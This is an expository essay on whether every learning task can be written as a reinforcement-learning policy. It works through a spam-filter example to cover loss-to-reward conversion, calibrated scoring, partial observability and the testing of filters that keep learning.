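# Can every learning task be written as a reinforcement-learning policy?

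## What does it mean to call every learning task a policy?

Machine learning is the study of programs that improve through data or experience, unlike ordinary programs, which follow rules that someone wrote out in full. Textbooks usually divide it into supervised learning, unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning treats the learner as an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives numerical rewards. The agent acts according to a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Researchers often remark that any learning task fits this description, so a program that sorts photographs or predicts the next word also counts as an agent with a policy. Some readings of that remark are close to trivial, while others are open to serious dispute.

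Here, a *learning task* consists of data or experience, a set of permitted outputs, and a standard for judging those outputs. The running example is a spam filter that sorts each message into the inbox, promotions or spam folder.

### Three ways to train a spam filter

In supervised learning, the filter's builders start from messages that people have already sorted. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a 2004 book chapter by Barto and Dietterich, gives the standard set-up. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input (such as the words and sender of a message) and y is the correct output, or label (here, a folder). The inputs come from a fixed probability distribution D(x). From the examples, the learning algorithm produces a function h, which maps any message x to a proposed folder h(x), even if the message was not in the training set. A *loss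 function* L(y, h(x)) measures how bad it is to propose h(x) when the correct label is y, and the aim is to minimise the expected loss, Σ D(x) L(y, h(x)). Nobody can observe all future mail, so in practice the algorithm minimises the average loss on the training examples, which is a good guide to the expected loss only if those examples are numerous and representative.

The choice of loss is part of the task. Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 messages, letting 20 spam messages into the inbox and sending 3 genuine ones to the spam folder. If every error counts as 1, the average loss is 0.023. If the owner considers losing a genuine message ten times as bad as letting spam through, the average loss is (20 × 1 + 3 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.05. A second filter that loses no genuine messages but lets 40 spam messages through has an average loss of 0.04 under both measures, so it is worse than the first filter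 under the first measure and better under the second.

Unsupervised learning is typically a search for structure hidden in unlabelled data, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook. Given the same pile of unsorted mail, a program might find clusters such as receipts, newsletters and personal letters, without anyone having named them in advance.

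Reinforcement learning applies when nobody supplies correct answers but something can score attempts. Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with a mobile phone user who walks around looking for better reception. The signal bars show how good the reception is at the current spot, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk. A mail filter would be in the same position if its owner never sorted any mail beforehand and only pressed a complaint button when a message turned up in the wrong place. Each complaint would count as −1 and silence as 0.

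A complaint about a message in the promotions folder doesn't show whether the message belonged in the inbox or in spam. This is *bandit feedback*, which gives the score of only the output that was chosen. A correct label is *full feedback*, because it shows how every possible output would have scored. (With only two folders and one kind of error, there would be no difference, since a wrong answer would reveal the right one.) Under bandit feedback, the filter may have to try a folder that doesn't currently look best to find out how it scores. Sutton and Barto observe that supervised learning, at least in its purest form, doesn't have this problem of balancing exploration against the use of what the agent has already learned.

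### Agent, environment and policy

At each time step, the filter receives an *observation* (a new message and any complaint about the last one) and takes an *action* (choosing a folder). The sequence of observations and actions so far is the *history*, which a practical program rarely stores in full. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the agent instead keeps an internal state z and updates it after each step by the rule z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), where a_t is the latest action and o_{t+1} is the observation that follows. For the spam filter, this *agent state* could contain the current message and a table of numerical weights for words and senders.

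The policy, π(a|z), gives the probability of each action a in agent state z. For an unexpected invoice from an unfamiliar address, the filter might have π(spam|z) = 0.80, π(inbox|z) = 0.15 and π(promotions|z) = 0.05. A filter that always picks the same folder in the same state is the special case in which one probability is 1 and the others are 0.

The people who send mail, the server that delivers it, and the owner who complains all belong to the filter's *environment*, as does everything else that produces its observations. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works. The routine that turns a complaint into −1 is therefore part of the environment, although it may run on the same machine as the filter. This routine defines the task, so an agent that could rewrite it at will would no longer face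 the same task.

A *reward* is the number that arrives at each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the rewards −1, 0 and −10 give a return of −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × (−10) = −9.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Since mail arrives unpredictably and the policy may be random, a reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize the *expected* return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

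The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r|s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. Given s and a, these probabilities don't depend on earlier events. Sutton and Barto call this a restriction on the state, not on the decision process, meaning that the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the same mix of messages would arrive whatever the filter did, the current message is a sufficient state, and the problem is of the simple kind that Murphy calls a contextual bandit. If spammers reword their messages after a week of being blocked, the state would also have to include something about what they have already tried.

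Textbooks usually write a policy as π(a|s), where s is the state of the environment. Murphy distinguishes the hidden state of the world, the observation and the agent's internal state, and treats the Markov decision process as the simplified case in which all three are the same. A spam filter cannot observe hidden state such as a spammer's plans, so it is safer to write its policy as π(a|z), where z is the filter's internal state.

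A policy determines how the agent acts, and a learning algorithm changes the policy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several agents, lists the two as separate parts of an agent. When the word weights are part of z, however, the function π stays fixed and learning changes z. Both descriptions are legitimate, so "the filter's policy" can mean either a trained filter with its weights frozen or the whole process that keeps revising them.

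### Three claims in one sentence

"Every learning task is a policy" is loosely worded, since a policy is a rule for acting, which is a different kind of thing from a task. People who say something like it usually mean one of three things, or switch between them.

The *representational claim* is that any learner's behaviour can be written as π(a|z). *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this claim explicitly. It presents supervised learning, reinforcement learning and generative modelling (learning to produce new data resembling the training data) as cases of one interaction process. The learner has a state, a function that turns the state and the latest observation into a probability distribution over outputs, and a rule for updating the state. In the supervised version of the spam filter, the learner files a message. The next observation contains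 the correct folder for that message and a new message to file, and the learner updates its state. In the reinforcement-learning version, the observation contains a reward instead of the correct folder, and the rest of the process is the same.

Their general definition of a learner or an environment does not include reward as a component, though an observation may contain a reward. The claim that every learning task can be written as a policy therefore doesn't depend on any view about goals. A filter that sorted mail into three folders by rolling dice would have a policy that gives each folder a probability of one third, but this wouldn't imply that the filter had a goal.

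The *objective claim* is that any task's standard of success can be written as expected return. This looks easy for the ordinary spam filter, because a small loss can count as a large reward. The general claim is close to Sutton's *reward hypothesis* that goals and purposes can be understood as maximising expected cumulative reward.

But suppose the filter's owner is waiting for letters from a hospital and considers any increase in the chance of losing one unacceptable, however much spam it would keep out. Each piece of spam in the inbox gets a reward of −1, and each lost hospital letter gets a reward of −K. One filter never loses a hospital letter. Another loses a single letter with probability p but lets through, on average, one fewer piece of spam. The second filter has the higher expected return whenever pK is less than 1. For any finite K, this happens when p is small enough, and the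 ranking by return then contradicts the owner's. (If the owner is choosing from a short fixed list of filters, a large enough K gives the right ranking. The problem comes from allowing arbitrarily small risks.) Both filters still have policies in the representational sense, but a sum of these rewards can't express the owner's standard.

The *practical claim*, which is the strongest, is that treating the task or the trained system as a policy with a reward loses nothing that matters for solving the task or understanding the system. It can fail even where the objective claim holds. Suppose the owner has 50,000 correctly sorted messages and wants as few errors as possible. Expected return can express that aim exactly. But if the builders hide the labels and report only whether each guess was right, they keep the same goal and lose information whenever the filter guesses wrong, because a wrong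 guess rules out only one folder and the label would have ruled out two.

Describing a learner only as a policy can also make it harder to understand. Suppose two spam filters have identical weights today, but one is frozen and the other revises its weights after each complaint. For every message that could arrive now, π(a|z) is the same for both. In a month they may behave quite differently, because their update rules differ and π alone does not contain the update rule. The return can also miss changes in the learner. Sanati and colleagues point out that a learner can lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in performance. A filter that had lost what it learned about tax-season fraud would collect the same rewards as before until the next tax season.

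### Who is claiming what

Sutton and Barto informally define reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward. They then narrow this definition by calling trial-and-error search and delayed reward the most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning, and by classing it as a third paradigm beside supervised and unsupervised learning. They also warn that the name refers to a problem, a family of methods for solving it, and the field that studies both, and that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes many confusions.

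Later in the book, they propose more broadly that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour reduces to three signals passing between agent and environment: actions, states and rewards. This combines the representational and objective claims, but only for goal-directed behaviour, not for every kind of learning. They are more guarded about the practical claim, and allow that the framework may not usefully represent all decision-learning problems.

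Barto and Dietterich make the objective claim for supervised learning. They write that any supervised task can be converted into a reinforcement-learning task through its loss function. They add in a parenthesis that it is unclear why anyone would want to do this, since the resulting problem is harder. They accept the objective claim but doubt the practical one, so quoting the first statement without the parenthesis misrepresents their view.

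The doubt depends on having labels. In KDnuggets' *Interview with Rich Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Sutton explains that a supervised learner playing a game needs examples of correct moves, perhaps from a human expert. These examples are not available in normal play, and they would limit the program to the expert's level. Wins and losses are less informative, but they are plentiful and don't impose that limit. Reinforcement learning is a sensible choice for games because the more informative feedback is missing.

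Some writing on AI control, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, uses "reinforcement learning" far more broadly than the textbook does. It applies the term to any training in which the algorithm receives the objective as numbers, and it counts internal steps, such as forming a representation, as "actions". Supervised learning is then an important special case. This is a choice of terminology. It fits the objective claim only for tasks where somebody can supply the numbers, and adopting it does not commit anyone to the practical claim. Under this usage, supervised learning is simpler because the information the algorithm receives does not depend on what the algorithm does, so it does not need to explore and can reuse old data freely. The filter trained on 50,000 sorted messages has this advantage over the filter that learns from complaints.

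"Supervised learning" has rival definitions too. The narrow one requires full feedback, meaning that the learner can work out the loss of every output it might have given. The wide one requires only some side information about the right choice. A reward is such information, so the wide definition makes reinforcement learning a branch of supervised learning. Accepting either definition doesn't commit anyone to any of the three claims, because both only sort problems by the feedback available. The argument for the narrow definition is practical, since analyses of how many examples a learner needs are much alike across the problems it covers, and the wide definition would leave those problems without a name of their own. The complaint-driven spam filter counts as supervised learning only under the wide definition, though its policy, rewards and mail are the same under both.

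## How is a learning task rewritten as a policy?

Rewriting a learning task as a policy means expressing the learner's behaviour as π(a|z) and the task's standard of success as a reward. The behaviour can always be expressed this way, but the reward can be written only after someone has decided a few things that the data leave open.

### One step of the process

Sanati and colleagues build their description of behaviour from an interface, an environment and a learner. The *interface* consists of two sets: the observations that the learner can receive and the outputs that it can produce. The environment has a probability distribution for the first observation and a rule for the probability of each later one, given the whole history and the latest output. The learner has a state, a *prediction function* f and an *update rule* u. Once there is a first observation o₀ and a starting state z₀,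 each step t has three stages:

- The learner draws an output a_t from the probability distribution f(z_{t−1}, o_{t−1}).
- The environment draws an observation o_t, with probabilities that may depend on the whole history and on a_t.
- The learner uses u to compute its new state z_t from z_{t−1}, o_t and a_t.

If the latest observation counts as part of the agent state, f is simply the policy π(a|z).

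Suppose the spam filter keeps a table of counts, one for each folder, for messages that contain the word "invoice". The counts start at 3 for spam, 1 for the inbox and 1 for promotions, and f turns them into probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An invoice arrives and the filter draws "spam". The next observation contains a new message and the correct folder for the invoice, which was the inbox. The update rule adds 1 to the inbox count. The counts are now 3, 2 and 1, so the next invoice goes to spam with probability 0.5, to the inbox with probability 0.33 and to promotions with probability 0.17.

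In the reinforcement-learning version, the filter again draws "spam" but receives only a reward of −1. This is bandit feedback, so it doesn't show which of the other two counts should go up. One workable rule subtracts 1 from the spam count, leaving counts of 2, 1 and 1 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Both versions start with the same policy, but the feedback limits which update rules are available.

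The label for a message arrives one step after the filter has filed it. The delay is deliberate because a learner that saw the label first would have nothing to predict. The table below gives the main cases in Sanati and colleagues' scheme.

| Setting | Observation | Output | Learner state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Next input, and the correct number for the previous one | Predicted number | Weights, optimiser state |
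| Classification | Next input, and the correct label for the previous one | Predicted label | Classifier weights |
| Generative modelling | Next data item, and the target of the previous attempt | Attempted generation | Model parameters, latent variables, buffers |
| Reinforcement learning | State and reward | Action | Policy and value parameters, stored experience |

An image generator, for instance, outputs an attempted image and then receives the real image that it should have resembled.

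The learner also has a second update rule, u′, which may change counters, memory buffers and the like but must not change the output probabilities. For example, a filter that has frozen weights but still counts the messages it handles is updated by u′. Having a separate rule for these updates distinguishes a finished filter from one that is still learning.

### Why such a policy always exists

Take any random process in which actions and observations alternate. The chain rule of probability gives

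P(a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …) = P(a₁) × P(o₁|a₁) × P(a₂|a₁, o₁) × P(o₂|a₁, o₁, a₂) × …

where everything is conditional on the first observation, o₀. Half of the factors give the probability of an action after a certain history, and the other half give the probability of an observation after a certain history and action. For example, suppose the filter sends a first message to spam with probability 0.8, and the owner then complains with probability 0.1. After that complaint, the filter sends the next message to the inbox with probability 0.5, and the owner stays silent with probability 0.95. Leaving aside the text of the messages, the whole sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.038. The learner's factors multiply to 0.4 and the environment's to 0.095.

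A learner can be written as a policy by taking the entire history h as the agent state and setting π(a|h) equal to the learner's factor P(a|h). The update rule appends the latest action and observation to the history. This requires neither a Markov process nor a trained learner. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) uses the same decomposition to connect an agent to an environment, with the agent supplying the action probabilities and the environment supplying the observation probabilities. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) calls the agent's factor a policy.

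The argument has a gap because the factors are defined only for histories that can occur. If the filter never receives a message in Finnish, no record of its behaviour, however long, determines π for Finnish messages. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the environment's response to arbitrary actions, the agent's response to arbitrary observations, and the joint process that arises when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment.

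Their example is an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit with a fair coin toss, another leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If the agent can leave the bit alone indefinitely, the accumulated readings can support infinitely many different degrees of belief about the bit, so predicting the environment under arbitrary actions takes infinitely many states. But if a controller always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, long runs without a reset never occur, and a finite number of states is enough to predict the joint process of controller and environment. A policy recovered from records of that process is similarly limited to situations that arose. Finding out what the filter would do in other situations requires examining or testing the filter itself.

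Ortega and Braun raise a different problem for learners that use such a joint distribution to reason about the world. The learner has to treat its own actions as interventions, because only its observations are evidence about the environment. A filter that has just sent ten messages to spam shouldn't conclude that spam is common because the word "spam" now appears ten times in its history.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a mathematical theory of an ideal general agent, also uses the whole history as the state, to avoid assuming that the environment is Markov or fully observable. As a result, no state ever occurs twice. With three folders and either a complaint or silence after each message, there are 6²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, even ignoring differences between messages. A filter that stored a separate rule for each history would never use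 the same rule twice. Real learners compress the history into something much smaller, and how well they generalise depends largely on how they compress it, which the proof does not specify.

The representational claim is therefore true, but it rules out almost nothing. Sanati and colleagues apply their definitions to a clock that advances by one unit per tick, a lookup table with unlimited memory and a learner whose state never changes, and all three have policies. So we can't tell how a system was trained, how capable it is or what it is for just from knowing that it has a policy.

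The common form is still useful as a shared vocabulary. It let Sanati and colleagues define one measure of forgetting and apply it to all the settings in the table. But they used a different measure of distance between distributions for the generative task than for regression and classification, and they caution that the absolute values are specific to each domain.

### Turning a loss into a reward

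The simplest form of Barto and Dietterich's conversion from losses to rewards is r = −L(y, a), where a is the filter's chosen folder and y is the correct one. The expected reward per message is then

−Σ D(x) Σ π(a|x) L(y, a)

where the outer sum runs over messages x and the inner one over folders a. This is exactly minus the expected loss, so the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one with the lowest expected loss.

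Not every way of turning smaller losses into larger rewards has this property. Suppose filter A has a loss of 2 on every message, while filter B has a loss of 0 on half of them and 3 on the other half. B's expected loss is 1.5, so B is better. But if the reward is −L², which also falls as the loss rises, A expects −4 and B expects −4.5, and the order is reversed. The safe conversions have the form r = c − kL, with k positive. (When the loss can only be 0 or 1, any decreasing conversion has this form, so the problem doesn't arise.)

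The builders must also decide which outputs to reward. In ordinary supervised learning, only the finished filter's errors matter, but the return adds up rewards over the whole run, which may include the period when the filter is still learning. If the filter has 50,000 messages to train on, its builders can set the reward to zero for those and use −L only afterwards. An owner who runs the filter on real mail from the first day might prefer to count every error. These two choices define different tasks, even though the loss function is the same.

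The agent can still see labels after the conversion. Hutter describes a version of supervised learning in which the environment shows the agent complete pairs, such as an object and one of its properties, mixed with pairs in which a question mark replaces the property. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an answer that fits and 0 otherwise. Hutter argues, though without a full proof, that the agent would learn the relation between objects and properties from the complete pairs, so the rewards would only have to teach it to fill in the question marks. Similarly, the filter can receive the owner's 50,000 sorted messages as observations, while its rewards depend only on how it files new mail.

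Barto and Dietterich see no general way to convert a reinforcement-learning task into a supervised one. A supervised learner has to reproduce an unknown function, whereas a reinforcement learner only has to find where the reward is highest. Suppose the true expected rewards for three folders are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a learner estimates them as 9, 2 and 1. The estimates are very inaccurate, but they still lead the learner to choose the right folder.

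### Predicting a sequence for reward

A loss on a single prediction is easy to convert into a reward. When an agent makes many predictions and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, it is less obvious that it will make its best prediction at each step. It might make a bad prediction now in order to do better later, just as a good chess player will give up a piece for a better position.

Hutter considers an agent that predicts a sequence of bits b₁, b₂, b₃, … and knows the sequence's probability distribution. Its action a_k is a guess at the next bit, and it receives a reward of 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if not. It needs no other observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. The predictor with the fewest expected errors always guesses whichever bit is more probable given the bits so far.

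Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), proved that the reward-maximising agent makes the same guesses. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence:

1. After the last bit there are no more rewards, so the expected future reward is zero whatever the agent guessed.
2. Suppose that, from step k + 1 onwards, the expected future reward depends only on the bits so far and not on the agent's guesses. At step k, the agent will learn the bit whichever guess it makes, and its guess has no influence on the bit. Its expected reward from later steps is therefore the same for both guesses.
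3. The guess at step k thus affects only the reward at step k, and the agent does best by choosing the more probable bit. Its expected reward from step k onwards again depends only on the bits so far, so the argument can be repeated for step k − 1, and so on back to the start.

For example, suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 0.7, and the second bit matches the first with probability 0.9. Guessing 1 on the first step gives an expected reward of 0.7, and guessing 0 gives 0.3. The first bit is then known either way, so guessing that the second bit matches it gives an expected reward of 0.9. The best expected total is 1.6, which is 2 minus the best predictor's 0.4 expected errors. In general, the agent's maximum expected reward over m steps is m minus the best predictor's expected number of errors.

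The proof relies on the agent learning the bit even from a wrong guess. With three folders, a wrong guess leaves two possibilities open, so the observation would in general also have to include the correct folder. Otherwise, some guesses might be more informative than others, and an agent could gain by choosing those.

The proof also relies on the agent knowing the probabilities. If it doesn't, Hutter has it use a universal prior, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For an agent that looks only one step ahead and a sequence generated by a program, he shows that the number of errors is finite, with a bound that grows like 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. For K = 20, that is about a million, up to a constant factor. Ordinary sequence prediction has a much stronger bound because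 each error eliminates half of the candidate programs, whereas Hutter can show only that each of the agent's errors eliminates at least one. He suspected that a bound proportional to K also holds for the agent, but called his arguments for this weak.

### One label or a whole distribution

The bit-guessing agent makes the best guesses but never reports how sure it is. The definition of an action determines whether rewriting the task as a policy preserves that information.

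Suppose a filter can't distinguish between messages in a group where 60% belong in the inbox, 30% in promotions and 10% in spam. Its action is to choose one folder for each message, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. If it chooses the three folders with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, its expected reward is 0.6π₁ + 0.3π₂ + 0.1π₃. This weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can't exceed 0.6, which the filter reaches by always choosing the inbox. Matching the true proportions would give an expected reward of only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

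The best policy therefore gives the folders probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, which don't reflect how often these messages belong in each one. This policy isn't *calibrated*. When a calibrated policy gives events a probability of 60%, they happen about 60% of the time. If the owner wanted to check by hand every message whose folder was less than 90% certain, this policy's probabilities would identify none.

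Now let the action be a whole probability distribution q over the three folders, and let the reward be ln q(y), the natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct folder. The expected reward is 0.6 ln q₁ + 0.3 ln q₂ + 0.1 ln q₃. It is highest when the filter reports the true probabilities p, where it is about −0.90 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). To see why, suppose the filter reports q instead of p. The expected reward then changes by Σ p ln(q/p). Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, this change is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σq − Σp = 0, and it equals zero only if q = p.

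Even when the action is a distribution, the choice of score matters. The table compares the logarithmic score with a simpler one that gives the filter a reward of q(y).

| Report (inbox, promotions, spam) | Expected ln q(y) | Expected q(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.46 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −1.26 | 0.56 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −∞ | 0.60 |

Under the simpler score, the filter does best by claiming to be certain: an honest report scores 0.46 and an overconfident one 0.60, as before. So the reward can preserve calibration only if the action set allows it, and whether it does then depends on the score.

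Ordinary classifiers output probabilities and are usually trained with the loss −ln π(y|x), which is also standard for next-token prediction in language models. Although these classifiers seem to choose labels, the loss depends on the probability that the policy gives to the correct label, not on any label it draws. A reward normally depends on the action, so this loss becomes a reward in the ordinary sense only if the action is the whole distribution. The policy is then a distribution over distributions, and the best policy always reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for such messages.

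*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) presents both kinds of objective for the task of applying a chain of functions to a starting value. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) The reinforcement-learning objective gives a reward of 1 if the final value is correct and 0 otherwise, while the supervised loss is the negative log of the probability that the policy π gives the correct value at each step, averaged over the steps. Each step has exactly one correct value, so a policy that gives it probability 1 is optimal under both objectives. The two objectives have different optimal policies only when the label is still uncertain given everything the learner can observe.

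### What has to come from outside

All these recipes start from an order in time, a fixed set of outputs and a score.

A stack of sorted messages has no natural order, but an interaction process has to present them in some order, which can affect the result. Sanati and colleagues gave the same four data points to three linear-regression learners in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule without approximation, made the same final predictions regardless of order. The predictions of the approximate Bayesian learner and the learner trained by gradient descent depended on the order. For the kinds of learners people mostly use, rewriting the task therefore adds a decision about order.

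The output set has to be fixed because a policy gives probabilities only to the outputs in it. If the owner adds a travel folder, the old policy gives it no probability, and the builders need a new interface. They could start with a larger set, but then even the useless outputs need scores. Hutter treats illegal chess moves as moves that lose the game. He also assumes that the output set is finite and the rewards are bounded, partly to guarantee that a best action exists. If action n earned 1 − 1/n for every positive whole number n, for example, there would always be a better action.

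The log score violates both assumptions because there are infinitely many distributions and ln 0 is −∞. A practical fix is to allow only whole percentages of at least 1%. With three folders, this leaves 4,851 possible reports, and the lowest reward is ln 0.01, or about −4.6.

The score is the hardest part to supply. Some tasks without labels still have an obvious one, such as the probability that a generative model gives to new data. Clustering, which *The New Associationism* (2026) calls a classic example of unsupervised learning, often doesn't. If someone gives a program a pile of mail and asks it to find the natural groups, the program has a policy, since it outputs an assignment of messages to groups. But the learning task is incomplete until someone specifies what makes one grouping better than another. The mail's owner could supply the score by rating each proposed grouping.

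More often, somebody chooses a formula. A common one describes each message by a few numbers and adds up the squared distances from each message to the average of its group; a smaller total is better. The best grouping can depend on the units. Suppose there are four messages, one for each combination of length (100 or 300 words) and number of links (0 or 3), and the program has to form two groups of two. If it measures length in hundreds of words, grouping by links gives a total of 4 and grouping by length gives 9, so it groups them by links. If it measures the same lengths in tens of words, the totals are 400 and 9, so it groups them by length. Somebody also has to fix the number of groups in advance or add a penalty for each extra group, because the total falls to zero when every message has its own group.

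## What does the rewriting assume about the agent and its environment?

An order, an output set and a score are enough to write down π(a|z) and a reward. How well these describe a real learner also depends on what z includes from the history, whether the learner keeps learning, and whether it interacts with the rest of the world only through observations and actions. An ordinary spam filter can fall short in all three respects.

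### When a summary of the history is enough

The whole history always works as the agent state, but a practical filter has to keep something shorter. A summary loses nothing if any two histories with the same summary lead to the same predictions about future observations and rewards, whatever the filter does next. Suppose each message from a certain sender is spam with the same unknown probability, independently of the others. The order of past messages then doesn't help predict the next one, and the standard way to learn the probability, which Murphy describes, needs only the numbers of spam and genuine messages so far. After 20 messages there are 2²⁰ possible sequences, about a million, but only 21 possible pairs of counts.

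If someone might steal the sender's account, the order of the messages matters. Ten genuine messages followed by ten spam messages suggest a theft, while the same messages in alternation don't, even though the counts are identical.

The filter sees the messages but not who controls the account, which makes this a case of *partial observability*. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places, each requiring a different action. The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the world has a hidden Markov state w and the agent's observations depend on w. An agent that knows the relevant probabilities can use Bayes' rule to maintain a *belief state*, the probability of each possible w given the history. The belief state is always sufficient for choosing the best action. But Murphy calls computing the belief state and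 the corresponding best policy "wildly intractable", so practical agents have to approximate.

### Two histories with the same state

An approximate state can merge histories that require different actions. Suppose a filter sorts messages into inbox or spam using only the words of the current message, and a message arrives with an invoice attached. Half the time, the owner has ordered something that week, and the invoice is genuine with probability 0.9. The other half of the time, the owner has ordered nothing, and the probability is 0.2. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

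| What the filter knows | Expected reward for inbox | Expected reward for spam |
|---|---|---|
| The words, and that there was an order | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The words, and that there was no order | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only the words | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A filter that stores past orders chooses the inbox after an order and spam otherwise, for an average of (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A filter that uses only the words averages at most 0.55, by always choosing the inbox. One extra bit of memory would help it, but more training data would not, because z is the same whether or not there was an order.

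*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) measures this kind of merging by its *distortion*. Histories that share a state can differ in the best expected return that can follow a given action. Distortion is the largest such difference across all states and actions. If neither past orders nor the filter's choices affect later mail, the distortion in the invoice example is 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2 for the inbox, and 0.8 − 0.1 for spam).

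They designed a learning agent whose long-run average reward falls short of the best policy over full histories by at most four times the distortion. This bound doesn't depend on how complex the environment is, but it requires average rewards to settle fast enough under the best policy that uses the agent's state. They also show that in some environments even that policy falls short by at least the distortion, so a better algorithm could tighten the general bound by at most a factor of four. For the invoice filter, the actual shortfall is 0.30, but the bound is uninformative because it allows a shortfall of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 when rewards only range from 0 to 1.

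Distortion can also be high even when merging does no harm. If the invoice were genuine with probability 0.9 after an order and 0.6 otherwise, the distortion would be 0.3, but the inbox would be the right choice in both cases.

Dong and colleagues simulated a service station where customers pay $1 on arrival. The agent can serve them slowly for free or quickly at $0.50 per time step, and customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had to wait long. The agent's state is a single bit recording whether a customer is present, so it leaves out the station's reputation. Yet the best policy is to always serve quickly, for an average profit of $0.50 per step, and the agent can follow it without knowing the reputation. Their agent learned from experience to improve on slow service, while two simpler agents kept serving slowly. One of these assumed a fixed arrival rate, and the other tried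 fast service only occasionally, which hardly changes a reputation that depends on the slowest of twelve customers. A state that leaves out too much to predict the environment may therefore still be enough for choosing good actions, but an agent may need to experiment more than occasionally to discover them.

### A frozen filter and a filter that keeps learning

"The filter's policy" can mean either a filter with frozen weights or the whole process that revises them. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, take the second view. They define an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. If θ(h) stands for the weights that the algorithm has reached after history h, and x is the current message, the learning filter is

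λ(a|h) = π(a|x, θ(h))

while a filter frozen at the weights θ₀ is π(a|x, θ₀). A safety test of the frozen filter covers one value of θ.

Suppose a filter has counted 98 genuine messages and 2 spam messages from a hospital's address, and files new ones in the same proportions. Its builders freeze the counts, run thousands of genuine hospital messages through the filter, and find that it files about 2% of them as spam. They consider this acceptable and release the filter with learning switched on. If someone wrongly reports 20 hospital messages as spam, the counts become 98 and 22, and the filter files 18% of genuine hospital mail as spam. After a total of 100 wrong reports, it files 51% as spam. The test accurately measured π(a|x, θ₀), the policy with the frozen counts, but the later error rates depend on the update rule, which the builders never tested.

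To test the learning filter, its builders would have to vary the history of reports as well as the message. This is manageable for this filter because two counts summarise any sequence of reports. A neural network trained by gradient descent generally also depends on the order of its data, so the builders could test only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. Alternatively, they could freeze the filter before release and repeat the test before every update.

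Freezing the weights isn't always enough, because examples in a language model's input can also change how it performs a task, which is called *in-context learning*. Suppose the filter is a language model that receives the owner's last 200 corrections along with each new message. Those corrections are part of z, so wrong reports about the hospital could still change where its mail goes. A test with an empty list of corrections would cover only how the filter behaves before the owner has corrected it. For the test to remain valid, the builders have to freeze everything the filter carries from one message to the next, or test it across the range of what it might carry.

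### Learning without an end point

Abel and colleagues define whether an agent is still learning relative to a *basis*, a set of policies that somebody has chosen to treat as fixed. For example, the basis might contain one policy for each possible setting of a network's weights, and a learning rule selects a member of the basis after each history. An agent *sometimes reaches* the basis if there is at least one history that could really occur after which it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. Otherwise, it is a *continual learning agent*. A task is a continual reinforcement-learning problem if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

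The choice of basis can change the answer. If the basis contains every rule for assigning a folder to a single message, the language-model filter may keep switching between members as corrections come in. If it contains every rule the network could compute from a message together with 200 corrections, the filter is itself a member and has never switched. Abel and colleagues accept this, and conjecture that any definition of learning and convergence must rest on some such choice. They argue that in practice the network's design and available computing power narrow the choice.

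There is also a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent ever settles. Special cases may be easier to decide. Builders can always make a system settle by switching off its updates, but they have no general test for whether a learner with its updates left on has finished learning.

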